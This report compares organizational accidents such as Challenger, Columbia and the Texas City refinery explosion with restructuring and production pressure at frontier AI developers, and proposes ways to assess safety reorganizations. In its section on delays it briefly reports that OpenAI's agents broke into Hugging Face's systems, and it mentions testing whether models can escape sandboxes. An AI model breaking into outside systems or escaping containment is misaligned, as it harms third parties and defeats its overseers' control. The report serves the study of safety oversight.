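# Restructuring and growth pressure at frontier AI developers, compared with organizational accidents in other industries

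## How organizations become less safe

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies have grown very fast and released models under commercial deadlines, and several have dissolved or merged safety teams. In older industries, investigators of explosions, plane crashes and shuttle losses have often traced them to similar conditions, in which reorganizations, cost cuts and schedule pressure had weakened safety work for years. Such events are called organizational accidents because their causes lie largely in management decisions made long before the final error.

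Research on industrial accidents lets us conclude fairly confidently that a company can become less safe through a series of reasonable decisions. Whether anyone outside the company could tell is a much harder question, for reasons found in the same research.

### Weaknesses that lie dormant

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) divides the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators switching off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness, such as understaffing or unclear responsibility, that does no visible harm until other failures combine with it. Designers, procedure writers and senior managers create latent conditions in their ordinary work. Their decisions, Reason writes, "may be mistaken, but they need not be". A manager may be right to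 leave two posts in a maintenance crew vacant to stay within budget, and the crew may cope for years, but the understaffing is still a latent condition.

Reason compares an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm usually gets through only when holes in many slices line up. Latent conditions make this more likely in two ways. They make errors more common by putting people under time pressure or leaving them tired and inexperienced, and they create lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Nobody can predict exactly which error an operator will make, but managers can find and repair latent conditions before an accident. One tool for this is management of organizational change, which means formally assessing, before a reorganization or staff cut, which safety tasks it will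 affect and who will do them afterwards.

### Drift toward the safety limit

Reason identifies the weaknesses but does not fully explain why they would accumulate over time. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a mechanism in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He represents all the ways a group could do a job as an area on a map, enclosed by three limits. The first is the cost beyond which the firm fails, the second is the most work people will accept, and the third is the limit of safe performance. A group that crosses the third limit may have an accident.

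No instruction settles every detail of a job, so workers keep trying small variations, such as taking a shortcut or changing the order of steps. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They would have no overall direction by themselves, but two pressures act on them. Management pushes for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Workers look for ways to use less effort, which moves it away from the limit of acceptable workload. Rasmussen argues that together these pressures will very likely move the work toward the limit of safe performance.

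People notice when money runs short or hours grow too long, but they are much less likely to notice that they are nearing the safety limit. Good engineering makes the limit harder to notice, because a hazardous plant has several defences, each able to stop an accident if another fails. When someone weakens one, the rest still hold, so nothing visible happens and the person doesn't learn that the plant is less safe. How close one department is to the limit also depends on what other departments have done to their own safeguards. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, passenger managers let too many people aboard, and operations managers put crews under time pressure. Each was saving money or time within its own job, and none could see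 the combined effect. After that, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour was enough to cause the accident. Rasmussen thinks that if a safety measure had prevented that variation, something else would very likely have caused the accident later.

Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but he thought they worked only while they continued. He preferred to make the limits explicit so that people could see how close they were to them.

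Rasmussen's model does not quantify how fast organizations drift or how close they are to the limit. He supports it with court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out firms that faced the same pressures and stayed inside the limit. Reason mentions studies of some organizations that did stay inside it. US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres worked under considerable time pressure for years with almost no catastrophic failures. He attributes this largely to a collective preoccupation with what could go wrong. Drift therefore seems to be a strong tendency that organizations can resist as long as they keep devoting resources to doing so.

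### When a warning becomes normal

Drift also changes what people count as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how people come to accept repeated departures from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong. Her example is the space shuttle *Challenger*.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings between the segments held in the hot gas. Engineers found after some flights that the gas had eroded the seals, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage and made fixes, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the evidence looked to them at the time. When a flight with less damage or none followed one with damage, the fix seemed to have worked. Some bad results came in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually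 erosion happened so often that it looked like the machine operating as predicted. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, advised against launching below 53°F, and managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven of its crew died.

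Production pressure, which comes from schedules, competition or budgets and makes safety work look like delay, contributed to this. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote that in order to keep flights on time people altered the safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". The essay *Reflections on safety* quotes this passage and Feynman's comparison of two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, 1 in 100,000 from managers and about 1 in 100 from engineers. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions.

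Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Senior reviewers knew about the O-ring erosion, but they relied on the project's engineers for the analysis, and each level of review passed the earlier judgment up to the next. Outsiders seem unlikely to recognize how serious such a problem is when officials who had the full written history could not.

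### Leading and lagging indicators

Outsiders and senior managers both need some measurement of the safeguards themselves. Counting disasters doesn't work because nobody can compute a meaningful rate from one event or none, and a single site can go years without a disaster, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009).

Safety specialists use lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as injuries or incidents, and leading indicators, which show safety controls weakening before an accident. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for chemical plants and similar sites, recommends one of each for every critical safeguard. The guide warns that most systems deteriorate over time and that major accidents frequently surprise senior managers who had sincerely believed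 the controls were working.

The line between leading and lagging indicators is less clear than their definitions suggest. A plant's managers could track how many alarm tests staff complete on schedule, how many alarms fail when tested, or how many fail in real use. Hopkins found that the HSE guide treats failures during testing as a leading indicator in one place and a lagging one in another. He thinks the label matters less than whether the events happen often enough to count. He also warns that a record of completed tests measures activity. A plant can fall behind on testing while every alarm works, or test on schedule and find that many are broken. The number of safety tests an AI developer reports running has the same limitation.

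Hopkins cites research which found that warning signs preceded virtually every major accident, and that the organization could have prevented the accident by responding to them. But noticing a sign is not always enough. Engineers had seen O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident. The finding also doesn't show how often similar signs appeared without an accident following.

### Safety work at a frontier developer

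A frontier developer has no boosters to inspect. Its safety work consists mainly of the following:

- Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue what their developers intend, and to check whether they do.
- Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for instance through cyberattacks. Most of it follows a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical" it must have safeguards in place during development as well.
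- Misuse safeguards are aimed at customers. OpenAI (2025) described teams that write usage policies, watch how people use its models and take action against violations.
- Security staff protect models from theft. Increasingly they also contain the models themselves, by running them in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments.
- Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning and actions for unsafe behaviour, both in training and in use.
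- Release decisions draw on the results of all the other work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents these protections as layers, so that if one fails the others still help. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before it goes to the public. This design is sensible, but Rasmussen thought such designs would decay unnoticed under cost pressure. In a hypothetical case, a testing team shortens its work from four weeks to two because it expects monitoring to catch whatever it misses, while the monitoring team samples fewer conversations because it considers the testing thorough. Both decisions are defensible, and neither has an immediate visible effect. This is the kind of change to look for in the real cases.

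Under OpenAI's published procedure for releasing models, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The group then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and leadership can approve or reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and, OpenAI says, has the authority to delay a release. The first decision is therefore made by executives who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. The committee's power to delay is a real check, but company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations, so its position is somewhat like that of NASA's senior reviewers. This structural similarity is not evidence that the committee has missed anything. Other developers may have different procedures, and OpenAI's own rules are changing. The company was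 rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Safety work competes with products for scarce compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run models) and skilled researchers. Chips can't train the next model or serve customers while they are running a safety experiment, and many of the researchers who can find a model's flaws could also be improving it.

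Delay is the easiest effect of safety requirements to document, because OpenAI acknowledges that its newer requirements slow releases. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares models for release. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, on the work needed to meet the new requirements: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". A second halt, after an incident on 20 September, lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家.

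In both of those episodes, safety took priority over the schedule, so production pressure does not always prevail. But the danger had by then become obvious. Vaughan notes that NASA, too, always stopped flights for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct. Its schedule left no time for a thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. How a developer handles an odd test result as a launch date approaches, when no danger is obvious, would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely get to see it.

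### The choice of cases

This report compares events in AI development with three industrial accidents. The shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003 after staff cuts, an explosion hit BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 after a merger and reorganization, and a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996 after the airline had grown very fast. AI developers have been through changes that resemble at least some of these organizational changes. Each accident also led to a public investigation detailed enough to trace management decisions back over years. For AI, the report covers five sets of events between 2023 and 2026: the changes to OpenAI's safety teams, safety testing before launches, the Hugging Face incident, the mergers of research divisions at Google, Meta and xAI, and Anthropic's revised commitments and staffing.

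Choosing accidents in this way leaves out organizations that made similar changes without an accident, because commissions rarely investigate them. The cases can therefore show how a reorganization weakens a safeguard and how the change looked to people at the time, but not how likely a similar reorganization is to end in disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit for their own set of accidents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The investigations' findings also depend partly on the accident model used, since its assumptions influence the results, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out. Reason considers latent conditions inevitable, so an investigator who looks for them in a large organization will find some whether or not they mattered. Findings are stronger when they connect a particular decision to a particular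 safeguard that failed.

For AI developers, evidence connecting a restructuring to a decline in safety work is usually missing. Vaughan could correct her first impression of NASA because the National Archives held the documents behind the commission's report. The record on AI developers consists mostly of company statements, press reports and accounts from former employees. When a company dissolves a safety team, the dissolution may be well reported, but the explanation is the company's own. It remains an inference that safety work suffered until someone can name a task that nobody did afterwards.

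## Columbia, 2003: staff cuts and a dependent safety office

A piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003 and punched a hole in the heat shield of the left wing. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated gas came through the hole and destroyed the shuttle over Texas, killing all seven astronauts (Lawrence Journal-World, *Shuttle report calls for NASA overhaul*).

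The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged NASA's management practices to be "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Board's report, traces those practices to the early 1990s. In a few places it links a particular cut or transfer of work to a safeguard that failed during the flight.

### A smaller programme

After the Cold War, NASA could not get budget increases, and its leaders chose to keep all their major programmes and run them more cheaply. The shuttle programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, while the agency as a whole lost 13 percent. From 1994 the White House made this worse by requiring NASA to cover any overrun on the International Space Station from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. Managers reduced the shuttle's costs mainly by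 cutting staff.

| Shuttle staff | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

As the workforce in the table shrank by 42 percent, flights also fell, from seven in fiscal year 1993 to four in 2002, so the remaining staff had fewer flights to support. But the shuttles were ageing and needed more maintenance.

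The cuts began in 1991, partly because of a perception that NASA had overreacted to the *Challenger* accident and built a bloated safety programme. An outside review in 1994 found that the first round had not significantly affected the programme's work. An internal review then concluded that NASA could cut another 5,900 people without compromising safety. Each review covered one round of cuts, and neither seems to have addressed how many rounds the programme could take. In 2000 an assessment team found important technical areas that were "one-deep", meaning that only one person covered each. NASA's leaders accepted that they had cut too far, stopped the cuts, and began hiring.

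The Board said there was no straightforward answer to whether the budgets had made the shuttle unsafe, but it concluded that by 2003 the programme was operating too close to too many margins.

### Work changes hands

In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended handing its operations to one contractor, with much less NASA oversight. NASA's own safety advisory panel thought the word "mature" suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that the agency was about to remove its most important protection, which was that government and contractor teams checked each other's work. NASA went ahead, and in October 1996 it signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, which took over many inspections that NASA employees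 had done. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, and it kept 35 percent of any savings.

The Board found that transferring responsibilities had complicated the programme and created barriers to communication, but found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk.

A much smaller transfer mattered more directly during the flight. Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had always done or overseen the debris damage analysis, using a model called Crater. Boeing finished moving this work to Houston in January 2003, and *Columbia*'s flight was the first without the California engineers' direct involvement. The Houston engineer who ran Crater was trained and certified to use it but had used it only twice before. Tests had validated the model for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece of foam measured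 about 1,200. The engineer had reservations about applying the model to such a large piece, and he didn't consult his colleagues in California.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result because the model had overstated the damage in tests with small pieces. They also concentrated on the tiles and did little analysis of the wing's leading edge, where the hole was and which was made of a different material. Nobody can know whether a California specialist would have reached another conclusion, but the move had taken experience out of a safety check, which makes it a good example of a latent condition.

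### The February 2004 deadline

In 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House and Congress put NASA on what the Board called probation. The agency had to show that it could keep to a schedule. The test became a single launch, scheduled for 19 February 2004, which would carry the module that completed the station's American core.

Managers considered the date realistic when they set it. Then technical problems grounded the fleet in the summer of 2002 and used up the spare time in the schedule. To meet the date, NASA now had to launch 10 missions in less than 16 months, so it planned work over the holidays and a third daily shift. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. During *Columbia*'s flight, seven flight controllers lacked current certification, and the coming schedule would have left them little time to renew it. Senior managers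 told the investigators there had been no undue pressure. Employees disagreed, and the Board concluded that the evidence supported them.

In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from that spot as an anomaly. This time they only assigned someone to study it, with a due date after the next launch. At the review before that launch, they accepted the argument that nothing had changed and that foam had never endangered a flight. Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager who attended the review, did not question this rationale at the time but later called it "lousy". This was normalization of deviance again, 16 years after *Challenger*. The deadline may have encouraged it, though the Board said only that the schedule may have begun to influence such decisions.

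### Safety staff without independence

After *Challenger*, a presidential commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organization, which reported to the centre's director, and shuttle safety work depended on the shuttle programme for its funding. Safety engineers' careers also depended on the programme, though less formally, because engineers at these centres would usually have to make their careers among the managers whose decisions they were checking.

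The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reports that safety personnel frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it. NASA, by contrast, had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

Safety officials were just as passive during the flight. On 22 January a safety manager at headquarters contacted two other safety officials about asking the military to photograph the damaged wing in orbit. One had heard that the foam strike was "in-family", NASA's term for an event within past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, the agency's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to shuttle management. Neither took the matter further. In 1996 O'Connor had resigned as head of the shuttle programme at headquarters because NASA was moving the programme's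 management to Houston, which he considered a safety issue. Given that resignation, he more likely deferred in 2003 because his office was not set up to overrule a programme in the middle of a mission than because he was timid.

### The refused photographs

Engineers needed pictures because the ground cameras had not recorded the impact clearly. One camera site lost track of the shuttle, a second was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and a third filmed only the top of the wing. The Board said the decline in NASA's ability to film launches "appears" to have resulted from cuts in money and camera staff.

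Three requests for military images went up the organization. Photo analysts made the first on 17 January, the day after launch. On 21 January a manager at United Space Alliance passed on a request from his engineers. The same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, wrote to his superiors: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

By the next morning two managers had contacted the Defense Department. Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several senior people whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures. All said no, but she did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it.

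A United Space Alliance manager told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need", a term most of the team could not explain. The team wanted images to find out how bad the damage was, but first had to show that it was bad enough to justify them. They gave up on the request, and on 24 January reported that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, while stressing how uncertain the analysis was. The spoken summary to Ham's team mentioned the uncertainty briefly, and the discussion moved to whether tile repairs would delay later flights. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

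The Board argued that Ham's attention had shifted to the next launch, for which she was also responsible. If foam proved to be a serious problem, that flight would have to be delayed, and the station deadline might slip too.

In a safety review, the people who want to proceed normally have to show that it is safe, so missing evidence is a reason to wait. NASA's managers reversed this burden of proof by requiring the doubters to show that it was unsafe, which made missing evidence a reason to carry on. The commission on *Challenger* had found the same reversal in 1986, when NASA wanted its contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch".

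The comparison with *Challenger* isn't exact, because *Columbia* was already in orbit and had to come down somehow. According to notes the investigators obtained, Ham said that even if the pictures showed damage, nobody could do anything about it. But no one had seriously looked for options, and the Board later found in a study that a rescue by *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible. The October foam strike is a clearer parallel, because the next shuttle was still on the ground and managers could have waited until they understood the problem.

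### The remedy and the Navy's example

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and any waivers (permissions to depart from them). NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported. A separate safety organization, also with its own resources, would oversee safety across the shuttle programme.

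One model for this was SUBSAFE, the safety programme the US Navy created for its submarines after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE sets requirements for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface after flooding. A manager who wants to depart from a requirement must get approval from a technical authority outside the manager's programme, and other officials audit the work. The manager still controls cost and schedule, but cannot relax a requirement alone to save time. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

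An article in SpaceNews objected that "NASA is not the nuclear Navy" and could not refocus its research and industrial work solely on safety and the disciplines that developed around submarines. The objection has some force, because waivers are easier to police when engineers agree on the requirements, as they largely do for a submarine hull. But although the behaviour of foam was poorly understood, an outside authority could at least have refused to let the programme keep flying on a rationale its own manager thought lousy.

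### What NASA built

NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review. It also created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named senior engineers. About a year after Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, NASA replaced this arrangement with one in which technical authority ran mainly through the space flight centres' engineering organizations, with a route of appeal to headquarters. This put the engineers closer to the projects, but it returned authority to the centres, whose independence had already been in doubt.

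Early opinion on the wider reform was mixed. In observations published by SpaceRef, some members of the task group that checked NASA's preparations to fly again wrote that organizational and behavioural problems were "still pervasive throughout the human spaceflight programs". They added that much of the ordinary workforce had understood the lessons, and that some workers had understood them all along.

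The arrangement has lasted. Minutes from NASA (2018) describe technical authorities for engineering, safety and health who independently oversee programmes. The minutes also cover a review, begun in February 2017, of whether NASA was meeting the Board's intent, so the agency still treated the question as open fourteen years after the accident.

After *Columbia*, the shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, with no further fatal accident. That record is too short to show whether the risk had fallen. If the chance of losing a shuttle had stayed at the 1 in 100 that engineers estimated after *Challenger*, 22 safe flights in a row would still have had a probability of about 80 percent.

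### What to look for at an AI developer

The first question is who funds the safety function, which at a frontier developer means providing compute as well as salaries. If the head of a product or research division can reduce the testing team's staff or compute, the team depends on that division much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme, even if the organization chart shows the team as separate.

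The independence of safety staff also depends on who can overrule them and whether that person is responsible for meeting the launch date. Written powers are weak evidence of independence, since NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop work. A case in which safety staff delayed a release against its managers' wishes would be much better evidence.

The burden of proof is the hardest of these features to see from outside, but a safety framework's wording gives some indication of who bears it. If the framework requires safeguards unless tests have ruled out a dangerous capability, the developer must show that the capability is absent. If it requires safeguards only once tests have confirmed the capability, the testers must show that it is present, and a rushed or inconclusive test makes release easier.

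## Texas City, 2005: merger, cost cuts and unassessed reorganization

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, were restarting a processing unit after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge covered only the bottom 9 feet, and it was faulty. About 40 minutes before the explosion, it showed the liquid at 8 feet and falling, when the real level was 140 feet. The liquid spilled over the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. A vapour cloud formed and ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured 180 other people. Those killed were in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent.

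These details come from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the accident. The board followed the example of the *Columbia* inquiry and looked for the management decisions behind the operators' mistakes. It connected some of BP's cuts quite directly to the failed startup. It also found that BP had a policy for managing the safety effects of reorganizations but had generally not followed it.

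### Cuts before and after the merger

BP acquired the Texas City refinery in its merger with Amoco in early 1999. Amoco had already been cutting costs there for years. BP's analysts calculated in 2002 that the refinery's fixed costs had fallen by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999, and its maintenance spending by 41 percent. After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent from the 1998 level by 2001. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target within a year. It spent less on fire drills, safety committee meetings, inspectors and training courses, and its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 percent in one year.

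In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25 percent cut in costs, although three workers had died at the refinery that year. The site's leader objected and got less than half of the cut reversed. The refinery had just made a profit of more than $1 billion, its highest ever and more than any other BP refinery had made. In Rasmussen's terms, the refinery was already far from economic failure, and the executives' cuts were moving it further away.

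BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. A company spokesman told the trade magazine EHS Today that BP's own accident investigation had not identified funding decisions as root causes. This is hard to reconcile with BP's conclusion in a 2002 analysis that the refinery's equipment problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". In BP's favour, maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, and an industry benchmark showed Texas City spending more than refineries of similar size and complexity. But a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, so the large maintenance budget was partly a result of earlier neglect.

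### The control room and the training department

In 1999 BP combined two control-room jobs, leaving one operator in charge of two units. In 2001 it gave the same operator a third unit. The company formally assessed both changes, and both times the assessors concluded that startups needed a second control-room operator. Managers never applied this conclusion to the section of the plant that exploded. Five months before the accident, an experienced supervisor again told them that one person was not enough.

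On the morning of the explosion, one operator was running all three units as well as the startup. BP estimated that routine duties alone took up nearly all of his time. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. His supervisor left mid-morning because of a family emergency, and nobody qualified took over. A second operator would have had a better chance of noticing that liquid was going into the tower and none was coming out, though the control screen made this hard to see.

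The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a similar connection in training. Between 1998 and 2004, BP halved the training budget for its South Houston sites and cut the training staff from 28 to eight. The refinery's share, about 60 percent of the staff, fell from roughly 17 to five. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching and covered facts such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment. Nobody taught control-room operators about the danger of overfilling a tower. The training department had been asking for simulators since 2000, but site managers would not pay for them. After the accident, the department's head wrote that the money the explosion would cost BP could have bought several simulators for every unit.

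Other weaknesses had little to do with the merger. Amoco had installed a new vent stack of the same unsafe type in 1997, although BP had a chance to connect it to a flare in 2002 and chose a cheaper option. Operators had also grown used to high liquid levels. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and no operator had reported it. This was normalization of deviance among a small crew, and there was no headquarters review like NASA's to pass the crew's judgment upward.

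### Responsibility for process safety

Refineries distinguish personal safety, which concerns falls, burns and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. Amoco had run process safety through a corporate group that wrote detailed standards and reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP saved money by dismantling the group and leaving most of its work to individual business units. Voluntary committees shared good practice between refineries but had no authority over them.

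In 2001 BP combined the Texas City refinery with four chemical plants, and the refinery's process safety staff joined a shared department that no longer reported directly to the refinery's leader. In 2004 BP split up the combined site and moved the process safety staff again. The refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the accident, five of them from 2001 to 2003.

Weeks before the explosion, managers asked a consulting firm, the Telos Group, why safety was so difficult at the refinery. The consultants replied that they had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time, and that safety initiatives lasted only as long as the leaders who started them. They also said managers found it easier to put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "later, on someone else's watch". Apart from any knowledge lost when managers left, frequent turnover thus gave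 each manager less reason to repair latent conditions.

News of the decline also did not reach top management. Managers sent the chief executive a report on 2004 that described "real advancements" in safety and left out the year's three major accidents at Texas City.

BP followed the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's recommendation and commissioned an outside inquiry under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries but did not try to establish the causes of the explosion. It found significant process safety problems at every refinery. It also found that decentralization had left BP with "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions.

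The panel also covered four refineries that had not had a disaster like Texas City's. Weak process safety seems to have been widespread at BP, even where it had not led to a catastrophe. A developer's clean record would be similarly weak evidence that its safety work was sound.

### Why the injury rate looked good

Before the explosion, Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers told a visiting executive that the rate was the "best ever". BP counted a death the same as any other recorded injury, so three deaths in a year hardly affected the rate.

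Most injuries come from simple accidents such as falls, which managers can reduce by making people follow rules. Explosions depend on conditions such as corroded pipes, broken gauges and tired operators, so a company's injury rate can improve while its equipment gets worse. Yet in 2003 and 2004 BP used the injury rate as the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, where it counted for 10 percent and cost measures for 50 percent.

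Better measures were available, and they were getting worse:

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes of hazardous material from equipment | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety actions closed | 95% | 79% |

BP had dropped the second measure from its bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager noticed that performance fell afterwards. Senior executives considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injuries were declining. According to the journalist Uchenna Izundu, the Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

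The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, also relied heavily on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. Its federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspection of any refinery from 1995 until the explosion.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake by relying on the rate at which its chatbot gives harmful answers. These answers are common and easy to count, and further training can reduce them. But a falling rate would be little evidence of whether anyone had properly tested if the next model could break out of a sandbox.

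### Assessing a reorganization in advance

Texas City's managers discussed the safety effects of their reorganizations only informally, and they did not formally assess the budget cuts. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already published a procedure for assessing such changes in 2003, in *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. The procedure drew partly on a 1992 fire that killed five employees at the chemical company Hickson & Welch. After a reorganization there, inexperienced team leaders had organized the cleaning of a dangerous vessel under an overworked manager.

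In outline, the procedure has five parts:

1. Managers list every task on which safety depends, including emergency duties, paperwork and other work outside anyone's main job. They need help from the staff concerned, because some of what people do appears in no document.
2. They record who does each task now and who will do it after the change, and look for tasks without a name beside them.
3. They add up each person's new workload, allowing for busy periods, and check that people have the skills for their new tasks. They also work through likely emergencies, since enough staff for a normal day may be too few in a crisis.
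4. They set conditions for going ahead, such as completed training, and do not reorganize or cut staff until they have met them.
5. They choose measures such as overtime or overdue maintenance, start recording them before the change, and review the results six months to a year afterwards.

HSE also recommends independent reviewers, because managers who are enthusiastic about a plan or short of money find it hard to judge the plan objectively.

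The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes in this way. That seems right, but the control-room assessments of 1999 and 2001 show how the procedure can fail. The assessors identified the problem and proposed the right remedy, but managers kept starting the unit without it. The 2001 assessors also asked for a simulator or regular emergency drills. BP recorded that the drill programme existed, but auditors found no evidence of it in 2003 or 2004. The fourth part of the procedure is therefore the most important, because it requires somebody to check that the conditions have been met and gives them the power to stop the change if they have not.

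### Legal requirements

Whether a company must do any of this depends on its industry and country. The table lists the British rules as HSE described them in 2003 and the American rule in force at the time of the explosion.

| Sites | Operator's duty | Regulator's role |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear sites | Control any change to organization or resources that may affect safety | Must agree to the most significant changes in advance |
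| UK railways | Revise the safety case for organizational changes | Must accept the changes |
| UK chemical sites in the top hazard tier | Review the safety report when a reorganization could significantly affect major hazards | Assesses the report |
| US refineries and chemical plants | Assess changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities | None for reorganizations |

The nuclear rule, licence condition 36, is the strictest. Before a major reorganization, the operator must show in writing that it will keep risks under control during and after the change, so the burden of proof falls on the managers who want it. Nuclear operators must also keep a register of the people with safety roles and their tasks, so they don't have to map these from scratch for each reorganization.

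The American rule would not have required BP to assess its merger, its staff cuts or the dismantling of Amoco's safety group. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on OSHA to require companies to evaluate the safety effects of mergers, reorganizations, downsizing and budget cuts, according to Oil Change International's *BP* (2007). The Board also made recommendations to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body that publishes guidelines and whose members include BP. The Center had advised companies since the 1990s to assess organizational changes such as the reassignment of employees. But in a 2002 survey, only 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their procedures, so voluntary guidelines had evidently not been enough.

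### A hypothetical case: splitting a testing team

A hypothetical case shows what the mapping exercise can reveal. Suppose a frontier developer has a central team of 12 people who test new models for dangerous capabilities. The company moves five of them to its research division, four to product and three to security. Everyone keeps a job, and the company can truthfully announce that it employs as many testers as before.

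| Task | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Three testers | The same three, in security |
| Trying to get round the product's safeguards | Three testers | The same three, in product |
| Testing for help with biological weapons | Two specialists, who check each other's results | One in research and one in product, each working alone |
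| Running the test software and keeping test questions out of the training data | Three engineers | The same three, in research |
| Combining all results into one report for the safety review | The team leader | Nobody, as the leader has a new job in research |
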